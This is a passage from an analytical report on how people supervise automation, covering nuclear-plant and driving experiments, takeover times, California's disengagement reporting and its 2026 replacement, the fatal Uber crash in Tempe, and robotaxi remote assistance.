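Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator. A computerised assistant helped the crews carry out procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual work. During the procedures, a pressure-relief valve failed to close. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, but their workload and their handling of the failure did not change significantly.

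Wickens and colleagues replied that this was the wrong kind of failure to test, because the valve was stuck but the assistant was working and could help the crews deal with it. The equivalent in a car is a tyre bursting while the driver-assistance system works properly. Such a case tells us little about what happens when the system itself fails to see a lorry, which is the kind of failure that matters most for takeovers.

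They also questioned how the experiment measured awareness. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings suggested that they lost touch with the work as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the failure. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews may have expected one after the first scenario.

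In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed an earlier control-room experiment with automated procedures. More automation made routine work more efficient, with no detectable effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. However, most participants were engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

In a 2009 experiment, operators supervised automation that took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. Researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the process and narrowed them down to 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

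The argument is also about whether levels of automation are useful to designers at all. Kaber, an engineering professor, started it with a 2018 article that acknowledged the inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still defended the levels as convenient and as the best guidance available until something replaces them. He wanted more detailed levels that would better predict human behaviour. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) called for descriptions of how people respond to each level that designers could use.

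Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would make the idea of levels of automation useful, since it had predicted so little in 65 years. They cited airlines that had based policies on a simple ladder of levels, then abandoned those policies because pilots switch parts of an autopilot system on and off in many combinations.

Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the laboratory findings apply in real workplaces. They note that aviation accident reports often mention loss of awareness, which suggests that professionals can experience it too. But these reports leave out the flights on which pilots recovered without trouble, so they can't be used to measure how much more often pilots fail to recover when a system does more of the work.

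### Degree of automation and the autonomous share

Most of these experiments vary the degree of automation, which is what a system is built to do. Some vary the system's reliability, and very few vary the autonomous share. A result about moving from advice to automatic braking can't simply be applied to a braking system whose autonomous share has risen from 95% to 99%, because the duties of that system and its supervisor have stayed the same.

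Jamieson and Skraaning describe an attempt to calculate something close to the share. In a 1998 control-room experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. To check these judgements, researchers used the simulator's records of how long automatic devices had been active and how long people had worked manually. One of their formulas subtracted total manual time from total automatic time. Others counted activities instead, or combined counts with durations.

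The formulas disagreed with one another, and none matched the experts' classification. The two researchers could have given a scenario almost any level of automation by choosing a suitable formula. They wondered whether the level of automation was an abstraction with no basis in reality.

A narrower explanation is that a power plant has many controllers, some of which may be running while an operator adjusts something else. The calculation of a copilot's autonomous share assumes that either the person or the machine is in control, which works for a car with one steering system. For a plant, someone must first decide how much weight to give each controller, and the calculated share depends on those weights.

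### Mental workload in partly automated cars

Driving studies come closer to comparing very different autonomous shares, because researchers can observe people both driving by hand and supervising a Level 2 system. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 such studies, 19 on real roads and the rest in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

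Researchers found no significant difference in mental workload between manual driving and partly automated driving, in which the system did almost all the steering and speed control. The takeover share is 100% when a person drives by hand and may be close to zero when the system drives, so it may fall sharply without measurably reducing the driver's mental effort.

This doesn't prove that the two kinds of driving are equally demanding, because individual studies found lower, equal or higher workload. They also measured workload in different ways. Some used questionnaires, while others recorded heart rate, pupil size or brain activity. In another common test, the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds.

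Researchers normally take slow or missed responses as a sign that driving is taking more of a person's attention. But when drivers in a 2018 experiment did worse on this test with Level 2 automation, the researchers took it as a sign of lower workload. Both readings are plausible, since a person may respond slowly because they are busy or bored. An average difference near zero could therefore include some supervisors under strain and others barely awake.

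The changes in behaviour were clearer. With the system on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as text or use the radio. Vasta and Biondi left out studies that gave people an extra task only while the automation was on, so such tasks did not create the difference. Drivers may have used the effort they saved on steering for something else, which would also help explain why their total workload hardly changed.

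An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found a large fall in workload. It compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed while the driver steers, and with "highly automated" driving, in which the system controls both speed and steering.

| Type of driving | Self-reported workload, from 0% to 100% | Tasks completed on a screen in the car, relative to manual driving |
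|---|---|---|
| Manual | 43.5% | 100% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 38.6% | 112% |
| Highly automated | 22.7% | 261% |

The workload figures come only from questionnaires, whereas Vasta and Biondi also used physiological measures and response tests. The systems differed too. De Winter and colleagues expected drivers of highly automated cars to be able to turn to other tasks, but a Level 2 driver, who steers just as little, must watch the road as closely as someone using cruise control. Much of the reduction in workload may therefore depend on drivers being allowed to stop watching the road, and a high autonomous share does not mean that they are.

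De Winter and colleagues also found that automation could improve situation awareness when drivers wanted to look for objects around them or were told to. Awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers used the attention that automation freed for other tasks.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers studying how drivers take over from automated cars usually first measure takeover time, the delay between a request or critical event and the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

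Many of the studies had tested the same takeover under two conditions, which gives the best evidence of what causes the differences.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the danger or system limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Doing a visual task with no device in the hand | +0.29 seconds |
| Receiving a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
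| Receiving a sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | −1.41 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second, so several of these differences could determine whether it stops in time. The figures for sound, vibration and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies and are less certain than the others.

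Using a handheld phone delays a driver's takeover much more than watching a film on a fixed screen, although both take the driver's eyes off the road. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

Alerts can't help when the machine fails to detect its own difficulty, as when a Level 2 car calmly follows the wrong lane marking.

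Drivers who have more time to take over often take longer because they use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Takeover time therefore reflects their choices as well as their abilities. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical takeover takes 2.15 seconds when it is urgent and 3.43 seconds when there is little urgency.

A later review of 51 studies also found that alerts shortened takeover times and that each extra second of available time lengthened them slightly. However, heavier traffic was associated with shorter takeover times in this review and longer ones in the 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Urgent requests were associated with 37% longer times, whereas the 2019 analysis found shorter times in urgent situations. This conflict may arise partly because an urgent-sounding request is different from a nearby obstacle. Both reviews also compared experiments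 that differed in many ways at once, so neither can fully isolate the effect of traffic.

### Fast takeovers and good ones

A driver who grabs the wheel within a second may swerve into the next lane. In the 51-study review, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane position and somewhat more crashes. People react fastest when a crash is already close, which is also when they are most likely to crash, so this association doesn't mean that reacting quickly causes crashes.

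Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time. They prefer giving drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors. According to one earlier review they cite, less than 7 seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver; according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. They do not set a safe limit themselves, because accidents depend on the slowest responses and their data are averages.

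A system with a lower average takeover time can still lead to more collisions. Suppose every driver using one system takes over in 3 seconds, while with another system 95% of drivers need 2 seconds and 5% need 10. The second system has the lower average, 2.4 seconds, but if a collision is 6 seconds away, one in twenty of its drivers will hit the obstacle. Some published averages are also too low because researchers left out participants who never responded.

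The autonomous share of driving time can be a misleading guide to safety. A driver who keeps control for a minute, until the road is clear, lowers the share more than one who swerves and hands control back after two seconds, even though the longer takeover may be safer. To judge whether a takeover was safe, analysts also need to record how hard the car braked and turned and how close it came to other vehicles.

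### When failures become rare

The main worry about a rising autonomous share is that as failures become rarer, people will be less prepared for each one. The most direct test would compare similar groups supervising the same system, with failures every ten minutes, every ten hours or every few months. Testing the last rate would take years, so most evidence about very rare failures is indirect.

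In experiments that varied the reliability of warning systems, people relied more on a system that was usually right and did worse when it was wrong, which resembles the lumberjack pattern. Other experiments have found complacency, or too little checking, when a highly reliable system worked properly for a long time before its first failure. But even one failure in an hour-long session is a thousand times more frequent than one per thousand hours of driving.

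Zhang and colleagues found that people needed an extra second for their first takeover. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so their averages include takeovers by people who had recently practised. Someone who last took over six months ago may respond more like a first-time participant. The studies can't show how long the benefit of practice lasts, because the second takeover came in the same session or the next one.

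The length of automated driving before a takeover might be even more informative, since it is the time between interventions. Zhang and colleagues thought it was likely to affect takeover time but left it out because many studies did not report it.

Laboratory studies may also underestimate how well people supervise automation. Experimenters often schedule failures at random, so participants can't learn which situations cause trouble. A driver who uses the same system every day may learn that it performs poorly in low sun or at a particular junction, and watch more closely in those situations. This knowledge doesn't help with a failure the driver has never seen before.

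Bainbridge argued that making the machine fail more often to keep people alert would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited an experiment in which people with a computer aid did worse because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Simulator practice or planned periods of manual control can maintain skills without giving people a reason to distrust the machine.

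Even if people do become less attentive, rarer failures can still make the whole system safer. Let $F$ be the number of failures that need a person in 1,000 hours, and $m$ the fraction that the person misses or handles badly. The number of unhandled failures is:

$$U = Fm$$

Suppose a car's automation fails 100 times and the driver misses 2% of the failures, leaving 2 unhandled. If engineers cut the failures to 10, safety gets worse only if the driver misses more than 20% of them. If they cut the failures to 1, at most one can go unhandled, even if the driver is asleep. The greatest danger may therefore come partway through the improvement, when failures are rare enough that people stop watching but still happen often enough to cause harm.

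No experiment described here measures how $m$ changes over such a wide range. The calculation also treats every failure as equally serious. Designers tend to start by automating what they understand, so the failures that remain may be harder for both the machine and the person than those they have removed.

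## Road tests with a safety driver

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads employ safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary. They supervise the car for whole shifts, whereas a laboratory session rarely lasts more than an hour or two. Developers have published figures on how much of the driving safety drivers do since the 1990s.

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a minivan whose computer found the lane in a camera image and steered. They reported that it steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. They worked the accelerator and brake themselves the whole way.

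Later that year, Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich tested a Mercedes called VaMP on a drive of more than 1,600 km from Munich to Odense, Denmark. The computer controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes for about 95% of the distance. That percentage is lower than Navlab 5's, but VaMP's computer did more of the driver's job. The safety driver had to step in about every 9 km on average, which is roughly every five minutes at motorway speeds.

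### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report certain takeovers to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The rule that governed these reports until 2026, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For a car with no driver, a disengagement meant switching the system off to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

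Every January, companies submitted a report covering the year to the end of November. For each disengagement, they described the type of road and the cause, and stated whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode. They did not have to report how long a takeover lasted or how far people drove by hand, so readers can calculate how often takeovers happened but not what share of the driving was autonomous.

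Much of the driving was exempt from reporting. As the DMV explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. The rule also excluded systems below SAE Level 3, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and commercial services with a deployment permit, such as Waymo's robotaxi service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies' test miles over roughly the same period came to about 23 million, so most of Waymo's driving must have been outside the reports.

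### Waymo, Zoox and Nuro

The last full set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. The mileages and counts below come from DMV data in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*. The 95% intervals use the Poisson method described earlier.

| Company | Test miles in autonomous mode | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
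|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

If disengagements occur at random at Nuro's average rate, about a third of 700-mile stretches will have none. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes limits on Uber's legal liability, misread that average when it concluded that Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention".

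The intervals do not overlap, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the differences. If Waymo and Zoox had the same underlying rate, Zoox would be expected to have about 52 of their 194 combined disengagements, and the probability of it having 20 or fewer would be less than one in a million. Even if clustering of disengagements doubled the standard errors, the two companies' rates would still be distinguishable.

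But the intervals account only for chance, not for differences in what the two companies counted or which roads they drove on. At Zoox's rate, Waymo would have had 55 disengagements instead of 174. The other 119 could be cautious takeovers of a kind that Zoox's staff left out, or could have happened because Waymo sent its test drivers mainly to places where its cars were not yet ready to drive alone.

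The second possibility is serious because the table probably covers only tests with a person behind the wheel. According to the State Assembly's paper, 4.192 million of the year's roughly 9 million test miles were driverless, and the three companies' miles in the table add up to 4.7 million, nearly all the rest. A company that trusts its cars on familiar streets has little reason to keep paying test drivers there. As its service grows, the driving it does with a test driver may become harder, and its disengagement figure may get worse even as its cars improve.

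Nuro's rate is about 30 times Waymo's, and differences in how the companies count takeovers or where they drive would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. The figures are a reason to ask Nuro what happened, but they can't show how much of the gap comes from the cars. The DMV states that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and its spokesman gave a similar warning in 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

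### Discretion, easy miles and late takeovers

Some of the strongest criticism of the measure has come from companies that did well on it. In 2020, Waymo said that the measure gave no relevant insight into what its system could do and did not distinguish Waymo from its competitors. Kyle Vogt, a founder of General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134% in a year.

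One problem is that, as The Robot Report notes, the DMV left each company to judge when safety required a takeover. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

The California DMV has described its rule for reporting disengagements in two ways. The legal text covers only failures and takeovers required for safety, but in its *Final Statement of Reasons* the DMV describes the rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed the legal text would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed the DMV's description.

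The result can depend heavily on which interventions are counted. In March 2017, the technology site Recode reported on internal Uber documents from a single week of testing. Uber's cars drove about 0.8 miles between interventions of most kinds, but about 200 miles, roughly 250 times as far, between critical ones, meaning those that prevented harm.

A company can also improve its figure by choosing easy roads. The reports record the type of road only when a disengagement happens, so readers can't adjust for how many miles were driven on quiet streets.

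The most worrying criticism is that ranking companies by disengagements rewards those whose safety drivers wait instead of taking over. Suppose a car gets into 100 situations over 100,000 miles, each with a 1% chance of a collision if nobody acts. A driver who takes over every time records 100 disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles, and probably has no collisions. If the driver always waits, the company reports almost no disengagements and ranks higher until a collision happens, and on average there will be one.

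This is an argument about incentives. The annual reports contain no evidence that a company told its drivers to take over less often, but such evidence would be unlikely to appear there, because the reports list only the takeovers that happened.

### Trends within a company and records of causes

The reports are more useful for following one company over time, since routes and definitions probably vary less from year to year within a company than they do between companies. The figures below are for Waymo.

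| Year of testing | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

The 2016 and 2017 figures come from The Robot Report, which gives 63 disengagements for 2017. With so few, the 95% interval for that year is about 4,400 to 7,300 miles per disengagement, so the improvement on 2016 could easily be chance. The 2018 figure is far outside that interval, and the rise to 2020, reported in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021), is larger still. The improvement in those years can reasonably be considered real.

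The 2025 figure is a third lower than the 2020 one, though by 2025 Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California without a driver. The drop is more likely to reflect a change in the work left for its test drivers than a decline in its cars. The trend probably stopped being a guide to the cars' ability at about the time they became good enough to leave the testing programme.

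Nuro's decline is similarly hard to interpret. Its cars averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, but a new vehicle, harder routes or stricter instructions to drivers could each have caused it. The cause can't be determined from the disengagement count alone, so the explanation has to come from the company.

Cruise's record is another reason to be cautious about a good figure. In 2020 it averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement, almost the same as Waymo. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, stopped, and then dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise lost its permit to operate without a human driver and never regained it. One crash can't establish how well the measure predicts safety, and this car had no safety driver. But the DMV could not have learned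 from a count of takeovers how the car would behave after a collision.

The descriptions of causes may be more useful than the counts. The Robot Report lists the causes of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017:

| Cause | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Unwanted manoeuvre by the car | 19 |
| Error in perceiving the surroundings | 16 |
| Hardware problem | 13 |
| Software problem | 9 |
| Wrong prediction of what others would do | 5 |
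| Reckless road user | 1 |

An engineer could see from this that perception caused trouble about three times as often as prediction, and a regulator could see that Waymo blamed another road user only once. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used California's reports in this way to look for the limitations of automated driving systems. But the companies chose their own categories, and "unwanted manoeuvre" describes what the car did without explaining why.

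In *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Hawkins saw the argument over the reports as a reminder that outsiders had little else to judge the companies by.

### The 2026 rules

California stopped requiring disengagement reports when new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV wrote that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights" and had included takeovers for routine or voluntary reasons. It also said that the industry had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued for other measures. The regulated companies therefore helped choose the replacement, although many of their objections to the old measure were sound.

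The California DMV still collects information about some takeovers. Its *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. It defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and includes cases of degraded performance. Companies can no longer leave out one of these takeovers because a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.

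The reports are now monthly and give the time, the coordinates and a cause from a standard list. According to the DMV's memo to manufacturers, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), they began on 26 August 2026. Companies also report other events:

| Report | What it covers | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction | Monthly | No | Quarterly, for Level 3 |
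| Immobilisations | Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves them | No | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Sharp slowing by the system on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Braking counts as hard if the car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) of speed. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on a driver's decision to step in. Extending some of the reports to commercial services also closes part of the largest gap in the old system.

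But the narrower definition may leave out some of the most informative takeovers. Suppose a car in perfect working order misjudges where a cyclist is going, and its test driver brakes. The old rule covered this because safety required the takeover. The new rule requires the company to report it only if the misjudgement counts as a malfunction. One could argue that it does, because the new rule refers to degraded performance, so the new reports may again depend on how each company interprets the rule.

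According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the regulations also require a company with ordinary-sized vehicles to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it tests without one. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious failure shows with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once per 17,000 miles. The company must also submit a structured argument for the system's safety, and most of the case for removing the driver has to rest on this argument.

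### The fatal Uber crash in Tempe

Uber tested many of its self-driving cars in Arizona, where California's reporting rules did not apply. The public learned about its takeovers mainly from leaked documents. A few days after the fatal crash in March 2018, Daisuke Wakabayashi reported in the New York Times that Uber had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. He relied on about 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the tests. He contrasted the target with Waymo's figure of nearly 5,600 miles, but the two aren't comparable, since Waymo's covered only the disengagements that California required it to report.

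He also reported that Uber had begun sending out safety drivers alone instead of in pairs. The company aimed to start a driverless service by the end of the year. Managers in Arizona wanted to give Uber's chief executive a smooth ride when he visited in April.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

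| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system first detects Herzberg, but not as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It changes its classification several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognises that a collision is likely and starts a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
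| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification, it stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, so it had trouble detecting that she was walking into the car's lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The designers had added the one-second delay because the system often detected hazards that weren't there, and they didn't want the car to brake violently in response. If a collision was too close to avoid even with hard braking, the system slowed the car only gradually. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its self-driving system was in control. This made the operator responsible for emergencies, but the system didn't warn her until 0.2 seconds before the impact, far too late for a typical takeover.

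The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could have seen Herzberg without an alert. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system.

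The NTSB also criticised Uber for poorly assessing the risks of its tests, poorly supervising its operators and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It named two further contributing factors: Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

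Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### What role did the target play?

The crash sequence, the operator's distraction and the company's poor supervision are well established. The target is less certain, but the documents Wakabayashi described support it well. The claim that the target contributed to the crash is an inference, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the target.

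The evidence shows that Vasquez was looking at her phone. This contradicts the simplest version of the inference, in which she saw the danger and held back to protect the company's figures.

An indirect effect is more plausible. A car that brakes hard for imaginary hazards is unpleasant to ride in and makes its safety driver take over, so an engineer who needs to raise the miles between interventions has a reason to suppress that braking. Uber's one-second delay fits this account. But engineers would want to prevent false alarms even without a target, since a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. Showing that the target influenced Uber's decision to add the delay would take documents or testimony linking the two.

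California's new reports create a similar temptation, because a company can reduce its hard-braking count by making its cars slower to react. The DMV will be able to compare that count with crash reports, but crashes are rare enough that a small company could lower its count this way for a long time before a difference appeared in its crash reports.

The move from two operators to one is also hard to attribute to the target, because it saved labour without reducing how often the cars needed intervention. Uber said the second person's job had been to record data and that new software had made this unnecessary. Putting one person in each car also let the company test more cars with the same staff. A second person might still have noticed that Vasquez was looking at her phone, whatever their official job was.

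Uber's target of 13 miles per intervention suggests that operators can become complacent even when the car is not nearly perfect. At that rate and an average of 25 mph, a car needs an intervention about every half hour, and Uber's cars were struggling to meet the target. Most interventions were probably minor, and dangerous failures would have been much rarer. An operator could therefore take over several times in a shift and still go weeks without a failure that could have killed someone.

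## Robotaxis and driver-assistance systems in public use

When a robotaxi with no human driver gets stuck, a remote worker can give it advice or drive it by remote control, or the company can send someone to the scene. "Remote assistance" can refer to both advice and remote driving, but most companies use the term only for advice.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to seven American companies in February to ask how their staff help driverless vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Aurora's staff can advise a lorry on an unusual road closure, but they cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. The lorry's software follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers the lorry's request for advice, it should reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

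Advice can still affect a journey considerably. In Motional's letter, Samuel Wempe describes a car that encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends its plan to a centre in Las Vegas, where an agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blockage.

According to Tesla's letter, its operators can go further and drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. The low limit matters because video takes time to reach the operator. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and nearly 9 metres at 65 mph. Tesla did not disclose its delays, although its staff have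 the most use for a fast connection.

Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said in a February 2026 letter that nobody had used the tool outside training.

If remote help fails, someone has to go to the car. Tesla's Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A worker who reaches a stranded Cybercab therefore can't simply get in and drive it away.

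### What a mileage total leaves out

A company's total of autonomous miles can leave out all three kinds of help. When staff only give advice, the software keeps driving, so every mile counts as autonomous no matter how many questions they answer.

Remote driving replaces the software, but only over very short distances. Suppose a fleet covers 10,000 miles, and operators remotely drive stuck cars 100 times, for 50 metres each time, or about 3 miles altogether. The fleet is still 99.97% autonomous by distance, although its cars get stuck once every 100 miles on average.

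If a worker collects the car, the trip back to the depot is manual driving and is not counted in the total. The total is therefore the same as if the car had finished work there without trouble.

To measure how much help the vehicles get from staff, an outsider would need the number of help sessions per mile or the staff time per hour of driving. Markey's office asked for the number of sessions, but all seven companies refused to disclose it, according to the office's report.

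### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise had been more open about remote assistance. In November 2023, a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, its chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote in an online forum that staff were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports this figure and cites a spokesperson as saying that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

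These figures are consistent with each other. If we assume the cars averaged 10 mph, they would have covered four to five miles in 24 to 30 minutes, so a typical session would have lasted between half a minute and a little over a minute.

By the fan-out formula, one person could look after 25 to 50 cars that each need help 2–4% of the time. Cruise assigned each assistant far fewer cars, which left assistants free between 20% and 70% of the time. Some idle time makes sense because several cars may need help at once.

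Vogt added that the share was already low enough that reducing it further would bring no huge cost benefit, and that it was useful to have humans review some situations. Once one assistant can serve 15 or 20 cars, other expenses matter more. Cost is then a weaker reason to raise the autonomous share, and a company may prefer to let its cars keep relying on human help.

Cruise's test cars averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in California in 2020. In 2023, its driverless cars received human help about 6,000 times as often as those test cars disengaged. The figures are compatible, because a car can need help with a detour without having a failure that forces a test driver to take over. The spokesperson also said that cars often started a session before they were certain to need one. Still, using the 2020 figure to predict how often a driverless service would need human help would have given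 an estimate thousands of times too low.

Markey's office found a similar gap at Waymo. In its letter, the office cited a former remote operator who reportedly said he had to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in over 600,000 miles in 2020. The office said the reason for the difference was unclear. The operator likely used "disengage" for any time he stepped in, whereas California's rule covered only failures and safety takeovers on the state's roads. His account is one anonymous recollection, so it can't establish how often Waymo's cars needed help.

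### Vehicles per remote worker

Waymo has published how many agents it has on duty to help its cars, but not how often the cars send requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. About half of the agents work in the Philippines.

| Operator | Vehicles per remote worker | What the workers did |
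|---|---|---|
| Baidu, when its paid driverless service began | 2 to 3 | Monitored the cars |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Gave advice during sessions |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Answered requests and dealt with collisions |

The Chinese figure is old and comes second-hand, from the commentary *Baidu starts paid robotaxi service in China*. It may also reflect regulation more than how often the cars needed help. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. Baidu's staff may also have had a different job from Waymo's. According to Sixth Tone, safety operators for Baidu's service in Wuhan issue remote commands when necessary to avoid obstacles or accidents. Baidu's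 ratio therefore can't show that its cars needed 15 times as much help as Waymo's.

Even Waymo's ratio doesn't fully measure how much human work its cars need. The 3,000 cars include those that are charging or parked, which need little attention. The 70 agents are only those on duty, and a service that runs day and night needs several shifts. The ratio also leaves out the mechanics, tow-truck drivers and depot workers who deal with a car when remote help fails.

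Mileage is a better basis, because parked cars don't add to it. Waymo's cars drove over 4 million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. So few agents couldn't be driving the cars remotely, but they could be answering frequent requests for help. If every car requested help once a mile and each answer took ten seconds, the agents would be busy for 57 minutes of every hour and could just about keep up. Waymo might also have 70 agents on duty if the cars requested help once every hundred miles and it wanted plenty of spare staff. The number of agents therefore doesn't show that the system handles the vast majority of situations "without requesting human input", as an argument quoted by Human Progress claims.

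A company can also adjust the number of cars to suit its staff. In Zoox's letter, Christopher Nalevanko explains that the company tracks how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This keeps waiting times down, but the ratio may then stay steady even when there is a shortage of staff or the cars have improved.

### Is the frequency of help worth knowing?

Markey's office argues that the public needs to know how often people help the cars, because frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how its system performs. Its cars send requests for context even when they can proceed confidently, and according to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

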